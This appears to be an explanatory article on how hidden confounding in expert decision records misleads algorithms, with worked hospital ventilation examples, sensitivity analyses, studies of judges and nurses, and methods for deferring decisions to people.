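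A newer experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), tested how much an algorithm's predictions influence experts, using 19,545 cases in selective college admissions in the United States. Models that are equally accurate overall can give the same applicant different scores, so the experiment randomly varied whether admissions staff saw a more or less favourable prediction. Their decisions hardly changed. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but staff who give a score little weight may also miss useful information in it. The experiment did not measure whether the decisions were good.

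### Relevance, vivid events and feedback

The bail study gives the most detail about why outside information helps some judges and misleads others. Relevance is part of the explanation. Weaker judges were much less likely than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or who had an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict misconduct.

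In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, and judges may not describe their reasons accurately, but the answers match the court data. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Eren and Mocan in which a plainly irrelevant factor, a local football team's results, affected judges' decisions.

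Vivid events can also distort decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after a hearing in which a defendant already on pretrial release faced a charge of homicide or another serious violent crime. Such a case is almost no help in predicting how the next defendant will behave, yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, mostly because judges jailed people the algorithm rated low-risk. Misconduct among those released barely changed. Release rates fell by 0.7 points for white defendants, which could be chance, and by 10 points for other defendants.

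The weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rose by 0.2. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant. A study by Singh, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found a similar overreaction in delivery rooms. After a bad outcome with a vaginal or caesarean birth, doctors were more likely to switch to the other method for the next patient, and patients did worse as a result.

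A lack of feedback may explain why people keep making such mistakes, but none of these studies varied how much feedback people got. A judge never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. When someone she released commits a crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge. The recruiters in the hiring study were unlikely to supervise the people they hired, so they may not have seen which exceptions worked out. Judges with more years of experience did no better than others, which fits this explanation.

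Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about the people they released who then misbehaved. This could help a judge learn which of her impressions to trust, but only when she has released someone despite them. If she always jails defendants who seem agitated, for example, she will never find out whether agitation is a sign of danger.

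## Detecting hidden confounding and bounding its effect

Researchers who study past decisions can't see what the alternative would have led to, just as a judge who jails every agitated defendant never sees what those defendants would have done if released. The record of decisions therefore can't prove by itself that nothing relevant is missing from it. Namkoong and colleagues point out that some hidden variable would always make the comparison fair if we had it, because we can define that variable as the outcomes nobody saw.

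Every test for hidden confounding needs something beyond the recorded data, such as medical knowledge, a trial, data from other hospitals or an assumption about the shape of the data. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, distinguish such tests from sensitivity analysis. A test looks for evidence that the assumption of unconfoundedness is false, which isn't always possible. A sensitivity analysis can be done with any data, and calculates how wrong a conclusion could be if there were a hidden confounder of a given strength.

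### An estimate that doctors would reject

Sometimes the warning is a result that can't be right. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, estimated how ventilation affected the patients who actually received it:

effect on the treated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

Here Y(1) is 1 if a patient would die with a ventilator, and Y(0) is 1 if he would die without one. In the hospital with identical charts, 140 of the 500 ventilated patients died. Without ventilators, 225 of the 450 who were struggling would have died, along with 2.5 of the other 50. Ventilation therefore cut this group's death rate from 45.5% to 28%. An analyst who had only the charts would compare the 28% with the untreated patients' 9.5% instead of the 45.5%, and conclude that ventilation had raised the death rate by 18.5 percentage points.

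Plečko and colleagues found this pattern in intensive care records from Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg. They adjusted for age, sex, physiological measurements and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. In all three databases, ventilation still appeared to raise the risk of death by a clear margin among the patients who received it. Ventilating everybody might well harm some people, but doctors ventilate patients who seem to need it, and the researchers argue that experts would firmly reject the idea that ventilation harms this group. They call the estimate a "near-certain signature" of hidden confounding.

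They didn't survey doctors. An unsuitable statistical model could also produce the wrong sign, although it would have to do so in three countries.

This kind of warning only works when somebody already knows roughly what the answer should be. A biased estimate that looks reasonable will pass.

### Comparing the record with a trial

Hormone replacement therapy is a famous case of a reasonable-looking estimate that a randomised trial contradicted. Early observational studies suggested that it protected women against coronary heart disease after menopause, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. According to Kallus and Zhou, the observational study showed 40% to 50% less heart disease among women who took hormones. In the trial, the hormone group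 had so much more heart disease that the organisers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

The two results can't both apply to the same women, but a hidden confounder is only one possible reason they disagree. Kallus and Zhou present the case as an example of confounding. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, instead attribute the disagreement to how women entered the study. Many in the hormone group had started treatment before they enrolled. Women who fell ill soon after starting never joined that group, so the data left out much of the early harm.

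Demirel and colleagues propose a way to tell these explanations apart. They use the trial to estimate the bias in the observational study for each kind of patient. They then check whether the bias is larger for patients whose inclusion in the study, treatment or outcome is harder to predict from the record. Suppose doctors rely on a hidden cue for some kinds of patient but not others. Where they rely on it, their decisions will look erratic to anyone who has only the record, and the bias will also be largest there. Each source of bias should leave its own pattern:

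| Source of the disagreement | Larger bias where inclusion is hard to predict? | Where treatment is? | Where the outcome is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trial and study cover different populations | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden variable affects inclusion and outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treatment and outcome affect inclusion | Related, in either direction | Related, in either direction | Related, in either direction |

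In the hormone data, all three relationships were present, and the one with treatment was negative, which fits the last row. The researchers then limited the hormone group to women who had not used hormones before and who started soon after enrolling. The relationships with inclusion and treatment shrank, but the one with the outcome did not. The researchers suspect that the trial and the study also covered somewhat different populations.

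As a further check, they created a hidden confounder by removing age and menopausal status from the data. The relationships with treatment and outcome both grew stronger, as expected from the first row of the table. This is encouraging because the researchers knew what they had hidden. But their proofs assume that the hidden variable is unrelated to the recorded ones, and the table is harder to interpret when several biases act together, as they seem to here.

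### Outcomes that the action cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the action can't influence. A vaccine takes time to work, so it can't affect who catches the disease in the first few days after the injection. If vaccinated people catch it less often than others in those days, the two groups must have differed beforehand, perhaps because people who get vaccinated early are also more careful. Demirel and colleagues describe a COVID-19 vaccine study in which Dagan and colleagues repeatedly used negative controls to improve their choice of variables to adjust for.

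In intensive care, researchers could ask families how far each patient was able to walk a month before admission. Ventilation can't have affected that distance, so if ventilated patients were able to walk less far than unventilated patients with the same chart, doctors were choosing frailer patients in a way that the chart doesn't capture.

A negative control only helps if the hidden cue is related to it. For example, exhaustion caused by sudden pneumonia may be unrelated to how far a patient could walk a month earlier. The check would then find no difference in walking distance, even though the comparison of death rates was badly confounded.

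### Differences between hospitals

Two more hypothetical hospitals have the same kinds of patient and the same results from ventilation as the hospital with identical charts. Their doctors also ventilate 90% of the patients who are struggling to breathe, but they ventilate more of the remaining patients, 30% in one hospital and 50% in the other.

| Share of all patients ventilated | Recorded death rate, ventilated | Recorded death rate, not ventilated |
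|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 25% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 22.9% | 12.5% |

The recorded death rates change with the doctors' habits, although ventilation works equally well at all three hospitals. If the doctors had chosen at random among patients with the same chart, each hospital would have recorded death rates of 20% and 27.5%.

Karlsson and Krijthe test for such a link. For each hospital or region, they fit one model that predicts treatment from the recorded context and another that predicts the outcome from the context and the treatment. They then measure how closely the coefficients of the two models vary together across hospitals. To see how much of this could be chance, they repeatedly shuffle the treatment coefficients among the hospitals and measure again, using resampled data to allow for errors in the fitted models.

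The test relies on the assumption that how a hospital chooses treatments is unrelated to how its patients would respond to them. This assumption could easily fail. A hospital with an excellent ventilation team may ventilate more patients and lose fewer of them, which would trigger the test even if nothing was hidden. As the researchers acknowledge, a positive result can mean either that there is a hidden confounder or that the assumption is wrong. Unsuitable models also cause false alarms. In one simulation, false alarms became more common when the researchers fitted straight lines to curved relationships.

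For the test to detect hidden confounding, the hospitals also have to differ in how they treat patients or in how common the hidden cue is.

Karlsson and Krijthe tried the test on data about twins born in the United States, treating each state as a separate region. The background facts about the births were real, but the researchers simulated the treatments and outcomes so that they would know the right answer. When they hid some of the five confounders, the test detected the confounding more often than two earlier methods did. When it had all five, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. In other simulations, adding regions improved detection faster than adding people within each region, so a negative result from three or four hospitals is weak evidence against hidden confounding.

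### Tests on a single dataset

In January 2026, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, proposed a test that needs only one dataset and doesn't assume straight-line relationships. They suppose that the outcome has the form

Y = g(A, X) + h(U) + noise

and ask whether the hidden part h(U) is related to the action. The test fits a flexible curve that predicts Y from A and X, then fits it again with more weight on cases whose values of A and X are far from zero. If nothing is hidden and the curve has the right form, both fits estimate g, so they should differ only by chance. If a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, the curve absorbs part of its influence, and how much it absorbs can depend on the weights. A large difference between the fits is then a sign of confounding.

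The proof requires that the hidden part adds to the outcome, that the data don't follow a bell curve, and that the chosen family of curves can represent g. But if the family is flexible enough to match the recorded average outcome for every combination of A and X, both fits will return those averages, whether or not they are confounded. The family must therefore be flexible enough to fit the true effect but too rigid to fit the confounded one, and an analyst who knows neither effect can't check this. In the hospital with identical charts, only the action varies, so both fits would give 28% and 9.5%, and the test would detect no confounding.

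Chen and colleagues also used the twin data with generated treatments and outcomes. With 1,000 cases, their test raised no false alarms and detected more than 95% of confounders with a strength of at least 1 on the researchers' scale. At a strength of 0.25, it did no better than chance. Each outcome was a sum of squared variables, with the hidden part as a separate term, so the data had the form that the method assumes. The test did worse with a different family of curves, though it still caught strong confounders without false alarms. Nobody has shown that the test works on records with real treatments and outcomes, and it can't measure how strong the confounding is.

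### Asking why one patient and not the other

These tests can suggest that something is missing from a hospital's records, but the hospital needs to know what is missing to fix them. Plečko and colleagues therefore propose asking the people who made the decisions. Few doctors could list every unrecorded fact that affects both ventilation and survival, but it should be easier for a doctor to compare two patients, one she ventilated and one she did not, and explain why she treated them differently.

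The choice of patients matters. If both have a SOFA score of 5, the doctor can't give the score as her reason, so she is more likely to mention that the first patient was struggling to breathe. If the patient she didn't ventilate had a score of 10, the score is an even less likely explanation. But if the two patients also differ in sex or age, those differences may distract her. The researchers compare several ways to choose the pairs:

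- both patients have the same recorded values
- both have the same predicted chance of ventilation, given their recorded values
- the ventilated patient looks no sicker than the other on any recorded measure
- the pair is random, apart from one patient being ventilated and the other not

If a higher value of the hidden cue never makes treatment less likely, then in pairs of treated and untreated cases with the same recorded values, the treated case provably tends to have the higher value of the cue. In the hospital example with identical charts, the ventilated patient would be the only one struggling to breathe in 81% of pairs, and the unventilated patient would be the only one in 1%.

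When there are several hidden cues, they must also tend to occur together. In the researchers' example, almost every patient has exactly one of two hidden problems, and doctors usually treat the first. Only 12% of treated patients then have the second problem, compared with 88% of untreated patients, so comparing the two groups would point away from the second problem. This pattern is probably uncommon in intensive care, where patients who are very ill in one respect are often ill in others.

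If the ventilated patient looks healthier on the chart, the doctor has fewer recorded differences to mention. But choosing such a patient can backfire when recorded and hidden severity are closely related. In another of the researchers' examples, 18% of treated patients with the milder chart have the hidden problem, compared with 87% of untreated patients with the worse chart.

### Clinical notes in place of a doctor

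Plečko and colleagues' first experiment used data from real Boston patients, with simulated treatments and outcomes. They hid ten conditions mentioned in the patients' notes, such as pneumonia and heart failure. They haven't yet tried the method with doctors, and instead calculated how often an ideal expert would name one of the hidden conditions. Pairs chosen by recorded values, either equal or healthier-looking, did best, followed by pairs with the same predicted chance of ventilation and then random pairs.

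The second experiment used the actual ventilation decisions, with clinical notes standing in for what doctors knew. The researchers trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, to predict ventilation from a patient's measurements and notes. They selected 2,000 pairs of patients who had the same predicted chance of ventilation based on measurements alone. They deleted each medical term that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes in turn and reran the prediction. If the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point, they recorded the term as a candidate confounder.

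They sorted the 20 most frequent candidates by clinical meaning:

| Group | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Lung problems | 8, including fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and shortness of breath |
| Signs of infection or inflammation | 3, including fever |
| Bleeding and injury | 3, including bleeding inside the skull |
| Heart and circulation | 3, including high blood pressure |
| General signs of illness | 3: swelling, pain and nausea |

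The researchers themselves judged the first four groups, which contain 17 of the 20 candidates, to be clinically plausible confounders, but plausible candidates are easy to find in the notes of intensive care patients.

A more demanding check is whether adjusting for the candidate confounders removes the implausible result that ventilation increases deaths. The researchers re-estimated ventilation's effect on the treated patients, adjusting for the candidates as well as the original measurements. Adding the lung and infection groups slightly lowered the apparent harm, and adding the other two raised it again. None of these changes was statistically significant, and ventilation still seemed to increase deaths.

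The researchers suggest that the notes are too incomplete. Even highly relevant conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, appear in only a minority of patients' notes, so a missing term doesn't mean the patient didn't have the condition. The most important cue may also never have reached the notes. And deleting a word shows what the language model relied on, which may not be what the doctor relied on.

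The study gives good evidence that something is missing from these databases, but it doesn't identify what. A doctor might do better than the notes, although the researchers acknowledge that their method may miss cues people use unconsciously.

### Limiting how much the hidden cue can matter

If nobody can supply the missing cue, researchers can still ask how much damage it could do. The marginal sensitivity model, which Kallus and Zhou take from the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, puts a limit on how strongly the cue affects decisions. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model assumes that

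1/Λ ≤ odds(A = a | X, U) / odds(A = a | X) ≤ Λ

for some sensitivity parameter Λ of at least 1. If Λ is 1, the cue has no influence on the decision once we know X. If Λ is 2, learning the cue can at most double or halve the odds.

In the hospital with identical charts, half of the patients get a ventilator, so the odds based on the chart are 1. Doctors ventilate 90% of struggling patients, which is odds of 9, and 10% of the others, which is odds of 1/9. The true Λ is therefore 9. (Namkoong and colleagues' Γ, which compares two patients with each other, would be 81 here.)

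An analyst who doesn't know this can still calculate bounds. In importance weighting, a patient who had a chance p of ventilation and received it stands for 1/p patients, which equals 1 + 1/odds. Since the odds lie between 1/Λ and Λ, each ventilated patient stands for at least 1 + 1/Λ people and at most 1 + Λ. The lowest possible death rate if doctors ventilated everybody comes from giving the 140 who died the smallest weight:

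lowest death rate, treat everybody = 0.14 (1 + 1/Λ)

The highest possible death rate if doctors ventilated nobody comes from giving the 47.5 untreated patients who died the largest weight:

highest death rate, treat nobody = 0.0475 (1 + Λ)

This second formula holds up to a Λ of about 9.5. Beyond that, the weights would represent more than 1,000 patients, so the bound rises more slowly. The same reasoning gives the other ends of the two ranges.

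| Assumed Λ | Death rate if doctors treat everybody | Death rate if doctors treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 21% to 42% | 7.1% to 14.3% |
| 3 | 18.7% to 52% | 6.3% to 19% |
| 9 | 15.6% to 60% | 5.3% to 47.5% |
| No limit | 14% to 64% | 4.8% to 54.8% |
| True rate | 20% | 27.5% |

The ranges begin to overlap when Λ reaches 0.14/0.0475, or about 2.95, so the analysis guarantees that treating nobody is better only when Λ is below that value. At the true value of 9, each range contains its policy's true death rate but is too wide to help much in choosing between the policies.

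Assuming too small a Λ is worse than getting a wide range. An analyst who chose Λ = 2 would report that at most 14.3% of patients could die without ventilators, when the true figure is 27.5%.

### The E-value

Many medical papers report an E-value instead, a measure that Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest strength of association that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result completely. If the risk ratio RR is above 1, the formula is

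E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hospital with identical charts, the recorded risk ratio for death is 28/9.5, or 2.95, so the E-value is about 5.3. A hidden factor could explain the apparent harm if it was 5.3 times as common among ventilated patients as among the others and multiplied the risk of death by 5.3. When a risk ratio is below 1, researchers calculate the E-value from its reciprocal.

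That doesn't make the result safe, even though it sounds like a lot. Exhaustion is nine times as common among the ventilated patients, and it multiplies the risk of death by three with a ventilator and by ten without one. This is enough to more than explain away the apparent harm, and ventilation in fact saves lives.

For the OVISS study of vasopressin, Murray and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. This means that a hidden factor associated with both vasopressin treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole apparent benefit. They warn that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the results. Their figure matches the result of a common approximation that replaces the odds ratio, 0.81, with its square root, 0.90. Applying the same approximation to the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of about 1.27, so a confounder of that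 strength would be enough to make the interval include the possibility of no benefit. Prompt control of an infection's source, which the study couldn't adjust for, might plausibly be that strong a confounder.

### Policies that guard against the worst case

Kallus and Zhou use the sensitivity model to choose a policy as well as to judge one. Their method starts with a baseline policy π₀, such as current guidelines, and looks for the policy π that solves

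minimise over π: maximum over W of [V(π; W) − V(π₀; W)]

V is the estimated death rate or other loss, and W is a set of patient weights that the assumed Λ allows. For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights that make it look worst relative to the baseline. It then picks the candidate with the best worst case. If the baseline is among the candidates, it scores zero, so the method departs from the baseline only when another policy looks better under every allowed set of weights.

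Suppose the guidelines are to ventilate every patient with the identical chart. With Λ set to 1, the method would recommend ventilating nobody, as an ordinary analysis would. With Λ set to 9, it would keep the guidelines, because ventilating nobody could be much worse. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The proof requires that the true Λ is no larger than the assumed one, that every patient had some minimum chance of each action, and that the candidate policies aren't too complex.

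The method guarantees only that its policy will do no worse than the baseline, so the guarantee is weak when the baseline is poor. Kallus and Zhou expect the baseline will usually be no treatment. In this hospital, the method would then ventilate nobody, whatever the value of Λ, because the record contains no evidence that ventilation helps. The guarantee would hold, but 27.5% of patients would die.

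The worst case can also be too pessimistic, since it lets the hidden cue distort every patient's weight as much as Λ permits. Kallus and Zhou offer a version that also limits the average distortion. This suits cases where doctors mostly follow the chart and make exceptions for a few patients.

They tested their approach in a case study based on the Women's Health Initiative, where they could learn a policy from confounded observational data and check it against the trial. Ordinary policy learning led to harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline. Because the case study was partly simulated, it shows that the method can work under realistic amounts of confounding, but it doesn't show that the method would have given the right advice about hormones.

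For a series of decisions with one confounded step, Namkoong and colleagues calculate the design sensitivity, which is the level of confounding, Γ, at which a conclusion no longer holds. In their sepsis simulation, their bound supported the correct conclusion that early antibiotics were better up to a Γ of 5.6, just above the true value of 5. A cruder bound supported it only up to 1.75, because it ignored the requirement that the weights average to one. They also report that beyond about ten decisions, too few patients have histories that match the new policy to give reliable estimates.

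### Nobody knows Λ

Λ describes how doctors use information nobody recorded, so it can't be estimated from the record. If the chosen value is too small, the guarantee is false, and if it is too large, the method never recommends a change.

Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out a known variable, such as age or sex, checking how much the predicted odds of treatment change, and then asking whether the hidden cue could plausibly matter as much. This gives Λ a concrete meaning, but it assumes that the hidden cue isn't much more important than everything on the chart. That assumption may fail when the hidden cue is a doctor's view of the patient. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who make the decisions. A doctor may be able to say roughly how often she would ventilate an exhausted patient and a comfortable one with the same recorded numbers, although doctors may not describe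 their own habits accurately.

An analyst can also report the Λ at which the conclusion fails instead of choosing a value in advance, as with the E-value and design sensitivity. In the hospital with identical charts, the analyst would report that the case for ventilating nobody holds for any Λ up to 2.95. The reader then has to judge whether the hidden confounding could be stronger than that. Someone who has watched doctors at the bedside might think it is much stronger, but would have no reason to think so from the charts alone.

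A trial can rule out values of Λ that are too small. If the hospital ran one and found that 27.5% of patients died without ventilation, Λ would have to be at least 4.8 to fit the record. The hospital would then no longer need the bound for ventilation, because the trial would have measured the death rate directly. The estimate of Λ would be more useful for similar decisions that no trial has covered, provided that doctors rely on unrecorded information to about the same extent.

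## Recording more, asking the expert and leaving the decision to a person

A hospital that can't tell how much its doctors rely on unrecorded information could record more about each patient, ask doctors what they intend to do before a system decides, or leave some decisions to doctors. In the hospital with a thousand identical charts, each of these could do better than ventilating everybody, which is the best rule based on the chart alone.

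| Approach | Lowest death rate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the chart | 20% | A trial, because the record favours the wrong rule |
| Record who is struggling to breathe | 17.5% | A reliable observation of every patient |
| Ask what the doctor intends | 18.75% | A doctor at every bedside, and a trial |
| Leave the decision to the doctor | 18.75% | A doctor for every patient the system hands over |

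### Traces of a doctor's concern

A medical record can contain traces of a doctor's concern even if she never writes it down. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for such traces in the laboratory tests of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They predicted whether each patient would be alive three years later from either a test's result or its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind). Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 kinds of test.

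White blood cell counts show why. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom see patients in the middle of the night unless the patients are ill, so a 4 am test was a worse sign than an abnormal result. Whether the patient was in hospital at the time explained only part of this pattern.

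The timing of tests also reflects hospital routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) reports that staff usually collect blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds, while a patient with alarming symptoms may have tests at other hours. Researchers first attributed a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' blood sugar to the body clock, but later work found that testing sicker patients more often caused at least part of it.

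### A warning system built on nurses' charting

Nurses notice things that vital signs don't capture, such as a slightly paler face or a small change in alertness. With paper charts, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a value in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) points out that electronic records have no equivalent, and that colleagues rarely read the comments where nurses describe their concerns.

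The CONCERN early warning system looks for signs that nurses are worried about a patient in how they use the patient's record. It uses their comments, and when and how often they chart extra observations, to predict whether the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Everyone on the care team sees the prediction as a green, yellow or red icon that updates every hour.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. In the survival analysis, 181 patients died in 33,024 hospital stays with the icon, compared with 265 in 27,869 stays without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

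The extra transfers may be how the warnings saved lives, but they could also make the reduction in deaths look larger than it was. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. The trial also compared the icon with usual care, not with a warning system based on vital signs alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' charting.

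### When a trace isn't good enough

Suppose the nurses in the hospital with identical charts record extra checks for 90% of the patients who are struggling to breathe and 10% of the others, and that the checks don't influence the doctors. A system that is given the checks still learns the wrong policy, even though they are a fairly accurate sign of the hidden cue.

| | Recorded deaths, ventilated | Recorded deaths, not ventilated | True rate if all were ventilated | True rate if none were |
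|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks (500 patients) | 29.8% | 27.5% | 28% | 45.5% |
| No extra checks (500 patients) | 20% | 5.5% | 12% | 9.5% |

In both groups, the recorded death rate is lower without a ventilator, so the system still ventilates nobody. Among the 500 patients with extra checks, doctors left only 90 without a ventilator. Half of those 90 were struggling, compared with nine in ten of all 500, so they don't represent the group well. With these numbers, the nurses would have to be right about 92% of the time before the recorded death rate was lower with a ventilator among the patients they check most. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for errors in a trace, but they need further assumptions or more than one trace.

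A trial would give the system the right rule, which is to ventilate only the patients who get extra checks. The death rate would then be 18.75%, the same as under the doctors. But the system can't observe who is struggling, so the rule depends on nurses doing extra checks on the patients who worry them. If the hospital replaces the nurses' rounds with sensors that take measurements at fixed intervals, the extra checks disappear from the record. The system then ventilates nobody, and 27.5% of patients die.

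CONCERN also depends on nurses' decisions and expert opinions, and Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it wouldn't work without them. Even a change in how nurses chart could weaken it. If they learn that extra charting turns the icon red, some may chart more to get a doctor's attention, and others may chart less to avoid a false alarm.

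### Recording people at work

Hospitals could also record audio of conversations or track where a doctor looks. Gaze data would show that she watched a patient's neck muscles, but not what she concluded. In office work, much of the information people use to make decisions is on a screen, so a company can record a larger share of it.

In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of their screens, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to train AI agents to do work tasks. The agents were to learn to use drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. A spokesperson said that Meta would protect sensitive content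 and wouldn't use the data in performance reviews. But Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta paused the whole programme later that month, after sensitive data had been visible across the company. In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) still described the programme as suspended.

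Even without the leak, the recordings would have shown what people do at work more clearly than why they do it. If an employee delays an email because a colleague looked upset at lunch, the software records only a pause in typing.

Workers elsewhere have similar objections. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes a labour advocate who warns that employers can compile "dossiers" to punish workers or predict their behaviour. University researchers found that some common monitoring programs passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Monitoring can also change the work. One pharmacist's managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Her job included asking people with chronic diseases about their symptoms, often through an interpreter, so shorter appointments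 would probably have left her with less information to act on.

Recording one well-chosen fact is less intrusive than recording everything. If interviews about matched pairs of patients work with real doctors, they could help a hospital choose which fact to record.

### What the doctor was about to do

An expert's intention is a clue to what she has noticed, even if she can't explain it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how to use this clue, with the example of a dishonest casino.

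The casino has two slot machines. Half the players are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Sober players are drawn to machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink, while drunk players do the reverse. The players don't know they have this habit, but the casino does. Its machines detect whether the player is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, and the machine the player is drawn to pays less than the other.

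| | Chance of winning on the machine the player is drawn to | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober player | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk player | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. A state inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that each pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither set of data gives a reason to prefer one machine over the other. But a player who notices which machine she wants and then plays the other wins 45% of the time.

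If I is the intended action, the rule is to choose the action a with the best value of

E[Y(a) | I = i]

instead of the best E[Y(a)], which is what an ordinary trial measures. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored intentions won about 150 times fewer than the best possible strategy. An algorithm that used the intention fell short by about 11 wins. When the researchers also gave it past results from players who had followed their inclination, the shortfall was about one.

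In the hospital, the record shows what happens when doctors follow their intentions, and a randomised trial shows what happens when chance decides. Together they reveal the rest. The trial finds that 27.5% of all patients die without a ventilator. The record shows a rate of 9.5% for the half whom doctors leave without one, so for the half whom doctors intend to ventilate, the rate would be

(27.5% − 0.5 × 9.5%) / 0.5 = 45.5%

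The same calculation for ventilation completes the table:

| Doctor's intention | Deaths if ventilated | Deaths if not ventilated |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 28% | 45.5% |
| Don't ventilate | 12% | 9.5% |

The system should therefore do what the doctor intended, and 18.75% of patients will die. Using the trial alone, it would have ventilated everybody and 20% would have died, because randomisation discards the doctors' judgement along with the bias it causes. Recording the cue itself would allow a death rate of 17.5%. Asking about intentions can't achieve this, because the doctors misjudge 50 patients in each group and their intentions don't reveal which ones.

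With more than two possible actions, this subtraction is generally not enough. Researchers would have to ask each doctor which treatment she intends to give, and then randomise the treatment.

In this hospital the system always agrees with the doctor, so it adds nothing to her decision. It would be more useful where experts' impressions mislead them, as they seem to have misled the weaker judges in the bail study. For some kinds of defendant, a judge's wish to detain might even be a sign of low risk, and the system would then recommend release.

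The method saves the expert little time, because she still has to examine every case. She also has to state her intention before she sees the system's advice. If she knows that the system will decide anyway, she may answer carelessly, and her stated intention will then no longer indicate what it did in the data. The system can't substitute its own choice for her intention, because its choice contains no information about the patient's breathing. Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction to the field extends the method and describes a trade-off between optimality and autonomy.

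### Learning when to defer

Hospitals and banks would save more time if a system decided the easy cases and left the others to people. This is called learning to defer. The system has a policy π, which chooses actions, and a router φ, where φ(x) is the probability of sending a case with record x to a person. Training looks for the pair with the lowest average loss,

E[ φ(X) · (Y + C) + (1 − φ(X)) · L_π(X) ]

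where Y is the loss when a person decides, C is the cost of her time and L_π(X) is the estimated loss under the system's policy. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train the two parts together, so that the policy can specialise in cases that people find difficult. One version also sends a case to a person if it looks unlike anything in the training data.

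Hidden confounding makes the comparison between the person and the system unfair. People made the recorded decisions, so the average recorded outcome measures their performance, but the system's performance has to be estimated by importance weighting, which hidden cues can bias. In the hospital with identical charts, the router would compare the doctors' true death rate of 18.75% with the misleading estimate of 9.5% for ventilating nobody, and would send every patient to the system. The more skilfully doctors use what they see, the healthier their untreated patients are, and the better the system's harmful policy looks.

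Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, replace the system's estimated loss with the worst loss that the sensitivity parameter Λ allows. With Λ set to 2, the worst death rate for ventilating nobody is 14.3%, so the system would still take over. With Λ set to 3, it is 19%, so the patients would stay with the doctors. (Gao and Yin's formula gives somewhat higher bounds but the same two choices.)

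These choices assume that the method measures improvement over the doctors. Gao and Yin's main version instead measures improvement over a baseline policy, which in their experiments is to treat nobody. With that baseline, both their version and Kallus and Zhou's method would ventilate nobody in this hospital, whatever the value of Λ. Gao and Yin recommend checking the result against both the baseline and the people, and the comparison with the doctors would reveal the problem.

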